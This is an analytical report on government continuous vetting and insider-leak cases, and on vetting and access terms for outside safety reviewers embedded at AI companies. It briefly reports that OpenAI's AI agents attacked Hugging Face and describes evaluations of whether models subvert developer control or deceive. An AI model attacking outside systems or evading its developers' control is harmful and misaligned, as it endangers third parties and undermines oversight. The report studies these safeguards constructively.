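DCSA had enrolled all clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 2021, according to Biometric Update, so Jack Teixeira was presumably covered when he began posting secrets three months later. The government is still enrolling other workers. In the spring quarter of 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of everyone the government vets, but only 54 percent of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but don't affect national security. The Performance Accountability Council aims to cover the full workforce by September 2028.

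Clearance holders don't yet have the complete version of continuous vetting either. The council expects to move them to it in fiscal year 2028, once new software is ready. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "poor", partly because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

The software is part of the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that the Pentagon first expected to finish in 2019 and now hopes to finish developing in fiscal year 2027. Czyz testified in February 2026 that DCSA still had no reliable schedule for it, but that its new cost estimate was sound. GAO has also pressed the intelligence director's office, which sets vetting policy for clearance holders. By July 2026 that office had carried out one of GAO's 14 priority recommendations on vetting and other intelligence matters, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action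 on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

Contractors' cleared employees will still fill in a new questionnaire about themselves every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an analysis on a job board for cleared workers. But investigators will no longer routinely interview their friends and colleagues.

### What the alerts have turned up

The government's quarterly figures separate alerts about matters someone had already reported from alerts about matters new to officials. In the last quarter of 2025, by the job board's calculation, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per 100 people enrolled. DCSA's figures for contractors imply that roughly 3.8 million people are enrolled, which would mean about 43,000 such alerts a quarter.

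Such alerts are much more common than betrayal. If one cleared person in 10,000 betrays a secret over a 20-year career, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, officials would handle about 9,000 new alerts for each betrayer, and the betrayer might not have set off any of them.

Problems surely surface earlier than they used to. Under the old schedule, an arrest at a random time would have gone undetected for an average of three years until the next Top Secret reinvestigation, or five years until the next Secret one, unless somebody reported it first. Continuous vetting can eliminate most of that delay. It saves more time with people who hide their troubles than with people who report them, and those who hide them are probably the greater risk.

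The Performance Accountability Council publishes how many alerts were new, but its quarterly figures don't include how many led to a lost clearance. An older Army trial gives some idea of that number. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) described it in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, a study the Pentagon requested from RAND, a research organization, on continuous evaluation, as officials then called the method. In 2012 the Army randomly picked 4,000 cleared personnel, ran automated checks on them, and searched social media and commercial files of bankruptcies, court judgments and jail bookings. Thirty-five people lost their clearances and 18 kept access with conditions. The checks also found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debts that nobody had reported.

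About one person in 114 lost a clearance. At the same base rate, nearly all of those 35 people would never have disclosed anything, so the number of revocations doesn't measure how many leaks the checks prevented. The Army may still have had good reason to remove them, since someone who hides serious debts may be careless or dishonest in other ways.

In another 2012 trial, on Pentagon contractors, automated checks found problems in 35 cases that a traditional Top Secret investigation had missed, but missed problems in 23 cases that the traditional investigation found. The results support using both, but DCSA has now retired most of the reinvestigations that supplied the kind of information the automated checks missed.

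Cost was a large part of the case for change. Luckey and colleagues estimated that the government could save nearly $28 billion over 25 years, mostly because a Top Secret investigation cost about $5,600 while commercial monitoring cost at most $5 a month. They assumed that the system would cost little to set up, and they left out the cost of investigating the people it flagged. Both costs now look significant. The Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal year 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, though these systems support all vetting, not just continuous vetting. In the spring quarter of 2026, the backlog of alerts that needed an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000.

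### What officials can learn from the computer

Continuous vetting mostly covers a person's life outside work. For conduct at work, agencies rely on user activity monitoring, which records what people open, search, print or copy on protected computers. An insider threat program, an office that looks for employees who might harm the organization, usually does this monitoring. A 2011 executive order on protecting classified networks created a national task force to promote such programs. After a contractor killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, the Pentagon set up a center to combine record checks with reports of worrying behavior.

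The table gives what officials could learn from each method if both worked as intended.

| Event | Continuous vetting | User activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest, or a debt on a credit report | Yes | No |
| A payment from a foreign service | Only if it leaves a trace in a financial database | No |
| Opening files unrelated to the job | No | Yes, if the reviewer knows what the job requires |
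| Printing files or copying them to a drive | No | Yes |
| Copying a document by hand or memorizing it | No | Only that the document was open |
| Emailing a foreign government from home | No | No |
| A new grievance or political conviction | No | Only if the person expresses it on a work system |

User activity monitoring is much closer to the act agencies want to prevent, but the logs are enormous, and somebody has to decide which entries matter.

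The simplest systems send an alert when a person crosses a fixed limit, such as entering a wrong password ten times in a row. More advanced software compares each user's activity with their own habits or those of colleagues, or looks for known methods of attack. Someone whose job involves moving a lot of data, as Snowden's did, may look normal in those comparisons, and a search for known methods won't detect a new one.

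The software also raises too many false alarms. Managers of an intelligence research program told Luckey and colleagues in 2017 that false alarms had overwhelmed the existing systems, which had so far been of "little value". The Pentagon's insider threat center said that a model it was testing to produce a daily risk report was 95 percent accurate. If this meant that the model flagged 95 percent of betrayers and 5 percent of everybody else, then among 10,000 employees with one betrayer, it would probably flag the betrayer and about 500 harmless colleagues.

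Luckey and colleagues blamed a shortage of records showing what real offenders did on their computers before they were caught. With so few, software developers had to build their models on general ideas about suspicious behavior. INSA, an intelligence and national security association, found that many organizations also struggle to measure whether their insider threat programs achieve anything.

### Nathan Laatsch

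Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance and worked as a technical specialist in its Insider Threat Division. His duties included enabling user activity monitoring of other people, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by the security company Bastille (2025).

In early 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he disagreed with the Trump administration's values. Law & Crime reported that he claimed "intimate knowledge" of how his agency tracked its users. He attached pictures of two identity cards with his name and photo blacked out. The foreign government told the United States. The FBI traced the cards to Laatsch, and an agent began writing to him, pretending to write for that government. American officials have not named the country, but ClearanceJobs, citing *The Washington Post*, identified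 it as Germany.

Over three days in April, Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk, spending 40 to 60 minutes on each. He hid the notes in his socks or the bottom of his lunch box, typed them up and left a thumb drive in a Virginia park, where FBI agents collected it. He then asked for citizenship in return for more, saying he did not need money. Agents arrested him on May 29, 2025, when he delivered a second batch, and no foreign government received the documents. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026).

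A record check probably would not have found anything. The government reported in January 2025 that everyone in national security jobs was enrolled in continuous vetting, so Laatsch was enrolled when he wrote the email. The public accounts mention no arrest or debt, and he told the supposed foreign official that he did not need payment. His complaint was about the new administration, and no financial or criminal database would have contained it.

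User activity monitoring had a somewhat better chance of catching Laatsch. He avoided the most obvious traces by writing on paper, much as Montes had avoided them at the same agency by memorizing what she read. The logs would still have recorded which documents he had open and for how long. Whether that looked suspicious would depend on what his job required, and he knew what his colleagues looked for. He told the undercover agent that his colleagues could hardly open a case on him without his noticing, because they would have to change his system permissions.

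He was wrong about this, at least once the FBI knew whom to watch. Workplace cameras recorded him taking notes in April, and he carried on until his arrest. An agency can guard against dishonest monitors by having a separate team watch them. But a foreign government, not an American check, first exposed Laatsch by reporting him.

That decision was partly luck. ClearanceJobs compared Laatsch to Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, whom Brazil also reported after they offered it US Navy nuclear secrets in 2020. Someone who made the same offer to a hostile government might have found a buyer, and would be much less likely to appear in a list of known cases.

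### Ian Brinksman

The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, on October 23, 2026, after a referral from the agency. No court has found him guilty. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) describes him as a 42-year-old software developer with a TS/SCI clearance and alleges that he passed secrets to a romantic partner, knowing that she intended to publish them.

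The partner is a journalist with a Substack newsletter. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarizes the FBI's evidence. Between March and October 2026, Brinksman allegedly opened five classified reports unrelated to his work and was in contact with the journalist around those times. She published at least five articles with information that matched the reports. No more than six people visited the newsletter's page from the government building in that period. Investigators say Brinksman was the only one who had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles. They also drew on phone, email and building-access records.

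The NSA used its logs to find Reality Winner in much the same way. Investigators can use this method only once they have articles to compare with the logs. If the allegations are true, the logs helped identify Brinksman but didn't stop the disclosures, which went on for months.

If the first report was outside Brinksman's work, a prompt alert might have led someone to question him before he opened the next four. But a developer who connects computer systems may have innocent reasons to open unfamiliar files, and a reviewer would have had to know Brinksman's duties well to tell whether he did. Blocking his access to reports he didn't need would have been more reliable, provided he could still do his job.

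A record check would have found little. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Brinksman had debts or a criminal record, and credit records don't show personal relationships. An old-fashioned interview might have found more. In November 2025 he allegedly emailed a friend that he was helping a journalist he was dating to launch a foreign policy publication, and an investigator who interviewed that friend could have learned of it. But reinvestigations were so infrequent that one would probably not have taken place in the few months between the email and the first alleged leak. Dating a journalist is also legal and doesn't indicate a plan to leak.

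### Whether finding trouble sooner prevents leaks

The Performance Accountability Council's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) credited continuous vetting with reducing risk through tighter monitoring and better information. GAO surveyed 45 agencies and 626 contractors about the reform. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* reported that most of the agencies said continuous vetting had helped "mitigate risk, save costs, increase efficiency, or provide other benefits". An agency that had only saved money could have agreed with that. The agencies that meant lower risk were giving an opinion, and the survey did not compare leaks before and after continuous vetting began.

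Luckey and colleagues saw some signs that the early trials had been useful. The checks turned up unknown problems, pointed managers to new concerns, delivered information promptly and saved money. These benefits did not include a fall in disclosures. Most of the trial results were not public, and the researchers called the programs' effectiveness "somewhat obscure". They still urged the government to use the most thorough vetting available, because they thought the harm from insiders was so great. That is a reasonable argument for trying continuous vetting, but it applies equally to any other promising safeguard.

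They also stressed that continuous evaluation used the same kinds of information as the old reinvestigations but checked it more often. Its value therefore depends on the guidelines officials use to interpret that information, and nobody has shown how well those guidelines predict betrayal. A new debt may be a better warning than an old one because it is closer to the time when someone might be tempted. But most of the convicted insiders in the Pentagon's study had no known financial problem.

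The Aldrich Ames case is probably the best argument for the reform, because an automatic alert about his debts or his cash might have raised questions years before his arrest. But the CIA learned about the cash and failed to follow up, so the growing backlog of alerts is a concern.

The evidence so far shows that continuous vetting finds debts and arrests sooner, but not that it leads fewer people to disclose secrets. Researchers could at least test whether it reduces ordinary security violations. The Army chose its 4,000 people at random in 2012, so researchers could fairly compare their later violations with those of other cleared soldiers. If one in 20 people normally committed a violation, about 200 in the group would be expected to do so, and a drop to 150 would be large enough to notice. A larger comparison is also possible, because when Luckey and colleagues wrote, the Pentagon had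 about a million people in its pilot and millions more with clearances had yet to join.

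## Outside reviewers at AI companies in 2026 and what protects the material they see

When an AI company opens its safety files to an outside expert, the company and the expert's employer have to decide for themselves who gets access, what they see and what they may publish. The company can't look the expert up in a government database of clearance holders. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, both promised outside experts deep access in September 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's promise followed news that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

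Until then, outsiders mostly tested models remotely. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet. OpenAI also let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a questionnaire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

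### Anthropic and METR

On October 15, Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it might help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions.

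The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Sizov (2026) wrote for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the six get Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, though METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

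Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Yet METR published its first major findings after the announcement under terms that restricted Anthropic less. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. An earlier agreement may still have governed that work. METR could share its main conclusions about risk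 and list important evidence it could not discuss, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Anthropic did not use this power to suppress disagreement. METR had also read a private version of the company's August risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

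### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each group's work. Apollo and the nonprofit research lab Transluce also published their own terms.

| Reviewer | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers |
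| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The internal workings of models, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success at tasks | Saved copies of the model from that run, and records of its training, testing and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

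Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

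This is a strict need-to-know rule, much stricter than the one Jack Teixeira's unit applied when it invited computer technicians to intelligence briefings. Reviewers can't leak Slack messages they never see. But a safety review is partly a search for things nobody thought to show the reviewer, and Von Arx pointed out that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The rule may therefore keep a reviewer from doing her job, whereas a technician can do repairs without seeing reports on Ukraine.

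### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI's new terms limit its control over publication more clearly than the old ones did. METR did its June evaluation under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR said it had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information. It also said the review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

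Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

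Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request removals. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the full version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or removals to the same committee. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report the refusal.

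Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Such delays are common practice in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. But an impatient reviewer could break the terms by publishing a finding that OpenAI would have allowed a month later.

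### How the companies choose reviewers

Transluce gives the clearest account of vetting. OpenAI must approve the staff members Transluce embeds, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce does not say whether this screening involves a criminal records search, an interview or a résumé review. It also does not say what would disqualify someone, so applicants have no equivalent of the 13 adjudicative guidelines to consult.

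The descriptions of Apollo's and Goodfire's work that Mowshowitz quoted don't mention screening. OpenAI may well screen those teams too, since it would be odd to screen people for a six-week stay but not for a four-month one.

Sizov's summary of the Anthropic terms doesn't mention a background check either. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules mainly protect the public from reviewers who are too friendly to the company. They protect the company less from reviewers who want to expose it, because someone with no financial stake in a company has less to lose by revealing its secrets.

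The reviewers' employers therefore do part of the vetting. In a February description of its precautions, METR (2026) said it conducts background and reference checks when it hires. It didn't explain what the background checks cover or whether it repeats them.

Researchers who study these arrangements have concentrated on questions other than vetting. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from an AI governance research group, covers seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure, and escalation. Vetting has no heading of its own, though it might fall under terms of engagement.

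### Agreements, codenames and logs

Reviewers work under confidentiality terms, as cleared officials do. Transluce describes an agreement between two organizations, and doesn't say whether each of its employees also signs a personal nondisclosure agreement like the government's Standard Form 312. A reviewer who only breaks a contract would normally face a lawsuit and the loss of her job, not prosecution under the Espionage Act as an official might, though stealing trade secrets can be a crime.

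METR's internal rules seem aimed mostly at preventing careless disclosure. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. When a company gives it an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is involved. Only researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

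The rules cover slips an outsider might not think of. Staff should avoid confirming that METR has *no* access to a model, because someone could work out by elimination which models it can access. They should also be wary of forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they have inside knowledge of, and of putting sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

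METR sends logs from most of its systems to software that looks for hijacked accounts, unusual activity on its computers and unauthorized access to data. This resembles the government's user activity monitoring and has some of the same limits. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) records an auditor's examination of its security. A Type 1 audit considers whether an organization has designed suitable controls as of a particular date, but doesn't test how well they work over the following months.

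Embedded reviewers use the company's equipment, so METR's logs would not show what its team opens on an Anthropic laptop. Anthropic could record that itself, and OpenAI could do the same on the devices it supplies to Transluce. Neither Sizov's summary nor Transluce's terms describes what the companies record. If the companies log reviewers' activity as closely as the NSA logged printing, they could probably identify a careless leaker as quickly as the NSA identified Reality Winner.

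Working on site can therefore make deep access safer. GovAI argued that embedded assessments could give reviewers a fuller view while keeping the material under stronger security controls. A company can monitor a file more easily on its own computer than after sending a copy to a nonprofit. This advantage is lost if a reviewer memorizes what she reads, as Ana Montes did.

Reviewers' employers can also lose secrets even when their staff are loyal. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Background checks on employees would not have made either attack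 less likely.

### Government testers

Government employees also test AI models before release, and whether they need a security clearance depends on the job.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, has advertised jobs that require the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. This is a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions, not a national security clearance. In the advertisements, the Institute also strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, which adds a search of security service records, and warned that some posts need a higher level. The next level, Security Check, also covers a person's finances.

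The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its federal employees are investigated to determine whether they are suitable for government work, but passing that investigation does not give them a security clearance. A tester who studies a model's ability to help build weapons may well need one, while a colleague who works on measurement standards may not.

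A company can therefore infer less than it might expect from the fact that a tester works for a government. The British baseline check may not be much stricter than METR's own hiring checks, though METR hasn't published enough detail to compare them.

### Leaks and thefts at AI companies

The clearest proven theft was by an employee. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to prosecutors, he copied text from the files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method, a digital version of Nathan Laatsch's copying with pen and paper, worked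 for a long time.

Other employees seem to have wanted to expose a company's conduct. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Whoever showed her the agreement has not been publicly identified, so the motive is a guess. The threat of losing equity did not keep the agreement secret, and few reviewers will ever face such a large financial penalty for talking.

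Two disputes at OpenAI concerned sharing information with outside researchers. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said that he had removed anything sensitive from a brainstorming document about safety and shown it to three outside researchers for feedback. More recently, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied the accusation.

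If OpenAI was right about the three researchers, METR received leaked information rather than leaking it. The dispute also shows that once a company invites reviewers in, it can be hard to distinguish helping them from leaking. Anthropic tells its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues, so they have little reason to fear an ordinary conversation about safety. OpenAI protects its employees differently, with a list of approved contacts, so they know in advance whom they may talk to. Employees at a company with neither rule have to guess which conversations would count as leaks.

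Outsiders with trusted access have leaked too, though the known cases involved AI models and not safety files:

- In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the complete model on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly established who did it or why.
- In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access.
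- In November 2024 a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public for a few hours. They said that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity.

These people are a closer precedent for outside reviewers than Ding is, because a company gave them access without employing them. The artists also objected to how OpenAI treated its testers, a grievance an unhappy reviewer might share. But Meta and OpenAI gave access to far more people than the handful now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and supervised them much less. A copy of a model is also easier to pass around than an understanding of how a company manages risk.

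None of these cases, and neither of the two incidents METR disclosed in August, involved a reviewer embedded in a company to examine its confidential safety material. METR also keeps an internal log of slips and near misses, which presumably includes some small lapses by its staff. If a reviewer revealed confidential material in a private conversation, the disclosure might never appear in any public record.

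Even if no reviewer has leaked anything, too little time has passed for that to mean much. By early December, the six METR employees at Anthropic had been there for about seven weeks, less than one person-year in total. If one reviewer in a hundred leaked each year, a rate far above any estimate for cleared officials, the chance of a leak from that team by then would be under 1 percent. Transluce's staff were just starting.

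## Whether clearing AI reviewers would reduce leaks

The outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI got their access through contracts, company approval and checks by their employers. A government could also require them to hold security clearances. That would be unusual, because an AI company's safety files are mostly trade secrets, not classified information.

Current US rules make it difficult to clear AI reviewers, because agencies sponsor people for clearances only when their work requires classified material. METR's team at Anthropic would not normally qualify. The government would have to give such reviewers some classified work, classify part of what they read, or create a separate vetting scheme with similar criteria.

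### Who has proposed it

The most direct proposal comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. It concludes that government bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models, those that require examining a model's internal workings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarizes this position as leaving such tests to public auditors with "appropriate security clearances".

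They argue in part that AI audits may come to involve very sensitive information. In their comparison, people need extra security checks to see core information about a nuclear plant's cybersecurity, but not to see a company's accounts. AI information faced few legal restrictions in 2024, and they expected that to change. They studied who does the auditing in each industry and did not measure how well each system works, so their comparison shows that extra vetting is normal in some sensitive industries, but not that it prevents leaks.

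Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) treat clearance as one option among many in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defense think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The safeguards they list include security screening, access based on a reviewer's clearance or the scope of the work, session logs, need-to-know approval and systems that block file exports.

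The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, responds to a June 2026 executive order that set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It proposes that federally funded research centers that already handle secrets, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

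The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let large developers require auditors to read files on company premises and bar them from taking notes or copying or removing the files. Neither of the bill's provisions on auditors' access requires a clearance.

The closest thing to opposition to clearing AI reviewers is concern about who controls the oversight. Leicht, in *Send them in*, an essay on AI policy, wants outside evaluators in AI companies but fears that too big a role for national security agencies would "concentrate power far away from democratic oversight". He predicts that if NSA experts joined a company's Slack channel, the channel would go quiet. He doesn't discuss clearances, and he suggests that some evaluators could become federally funded research centers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports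 that more than 25 organizations have asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. They object to secret rules, which is a separate issue from whether reviewers are cleared.

### What a clearance could add

A clearance investigation is most likely to catch someone who already works for a foreign intelligence service, as Glenn Shriver did when he applied to the CIA. Government investigators can also search intelligence records, which a nonprofit can't do when hiring.

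AI reviewers would be attractive targets for recruitment. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is due to study OpenAI's largest training run, so a spy in the right job at METR might learn about both rivals. Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that some people will steal AI secrets to help companies in China.

A clearance also requires the holder to report changes that might affect eligibility and places her under continuous vetting. A reviewer who receives a generous consulting offer from abroad might therefore tell a security officer about it when she otherwise would not have. But a clearance adds little threat of punishment. The government's standard nondisclosure agreement covers classified information, so it would not apply to an ordinary company file. Trade secret law already protects many of those files, whether or not the reviewer has a clearance. Congress would have to create new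 penalties for cleared reviewers to face any beyond those in existing law.

Finally, companies and agencies might share more with cleared reviewers. Hurel and colleagues describe how developers restrict access because of security worries, leaving evaluators without the information they need. If a trusted credential led developers to grant that access, it could be worth having even if it stopped very few leaks.

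### Why it might add little

The criteria for granting a clearance have no demonstrated predictive validity. The best evidence in the 2009 review of the guidelines concerned foreign ties, which are irrelevant to a reviewer who leaks because she thinks a company is hiding a danger.

Writing a new criterion for such people would also be hard. Many reviewers probably chose this work because they worry about AI, so an investigator who treated strong convictions as a warning sign would reject some of the most motivated candidates, almost all of whom would have kept the company's secrets.

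A clearance also does not limit what a reviewer can copy. Chelsea Manning had one when she copied files onto rewritable discs, and so did Nathan Laatsch when he copied documents by hand at his desk. Other controls are needed to limit copying, and they work on both cleared and uncleared people.

Clearances would also be slow. A first-time Top Secret case typically takes longer than the four months Apollo Research's team will spend at OpenAI, let alone Transluce's six weeks. Unless the reviewers already had clearances when the companies chose them, most would finish their work before the government finished vetting them. Interim access would shorten the wait, but reviewers would then see files before their background checks were complete, as Ana Montes did at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

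American clearances are generally limited to citizens, which would shrink the pool of reviewers further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* raises a similar problem for government testing institutes, which may be limited to models developed in their own country when a test requires clearance and deep access.

Clearances would also give officials power over who may criticize AI companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to the companies they review and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. METR said it takes no money from leading AI developers. Officials who disliked a group could decline to sponsor its staff without finding anything wrong with them. That worry has grown since PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are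 reporting to the White House* (2026) that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The dispute over METR is partly about conflicts of interest, and the 13 guidelines would do little to resolve them. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A clearance might show that both are loyal to the United States, but it wouldn't show whether either is independent of OpenAI.

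### Forty reviewers

To compare screening with giving fewer people access, suppose 40 reviewers can read a company's full safety file, each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, and their decisions are independent. These numbers are all assumptions, but 40 is plausible because Stein and colleagues estimated that some tests of a single model could soon need 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month.

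If *n* people each have a chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Assumed arrangement | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 40 reviewers, 1% risk each | 33% |
| 40 screened reviewers, 0.8% each | 27% |
| 20 reviewers with the full file, 1% each | 18% |
| 20 screened reviewers with the full file, 0.8% each | 15% |

Halving the number of readers therefore reduces leaks much more than screening that cuts each person's risk by a fifth, and doing both reduces them a little further.

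The true risk could be far below 1 percent. At the rate in the earlier example (one betrayer per 10,000 cleared people over 20 years), one of 40 reviewers would deliberately leak about once in 5,000 years, though careless leaks would surely be more common. The ranking would stay the same, because at low rates the total risk is close to the number of people multiplied by the risk per person.

Assuming that screening would cut leaks by one-fifth probably overstates its effect. To achieve that reduction only by refusing people, at the Pentagon's 1998 rate, agencies would have to pick out future leakers about 70 times better than chance, or roughly six times better if every unfavorable outcome counts as a refusal. Deterring bad applicants could account for part of the reduction, but nobody has measured how much.

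Several changes to the assumptions would make screening the better choice:

- Screening cuts each person's risk by more than half, to below 0.5 percent. If an agency did this by refusing all applicants with an important issue, 37 percent of the sample in the 2009 review, it would have to catch nearly 70 percent of future leakers.
- The 20 people without the full file can still do similar damage. If each has more than about a 0.6 percent chance of leaking something just as harmful, narrower access loses its advantage. This could happen if a short summary contains the most sensitive facts.
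- Narrower access makes the remaining 20 more likely to leak, perhaps because they feel the company is hiding things from their colleagues. Their individual risk would have to rise from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.
- A foreign service is determined to recruit someone and simply goes after whoever has access. Cutting the number of targets might then barely reduce the risk, whereas screening might find the recruit.

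The example also leaves out what the other 20 reviewers might have found in the file. A company could prevent all leaks from reviewers by letting nobody read the file, but then nobody could review it. Narrower access is easiest to justify when the excluded people don't need the whole file, for instance because they are testing one safeguard.

### Spies, dissenters and careless people

The people who cause leaks differ greatly, which a single figure for leaks does not show. With narrower access, each reviewer sees only what her part of the review requires. A supervised reading room lets people read files but not take copies away. Access logs record what people open, search or print.

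| Threat | Clearance | Narrower access | Supervised reading room | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign recruitment | Fair chance of finding an existing tie; little effect on later recruitment | Leaves each recruit with less to steal | Stops most copying, but not memorizing | Can show odd searches, but not misuse of files the job requires |
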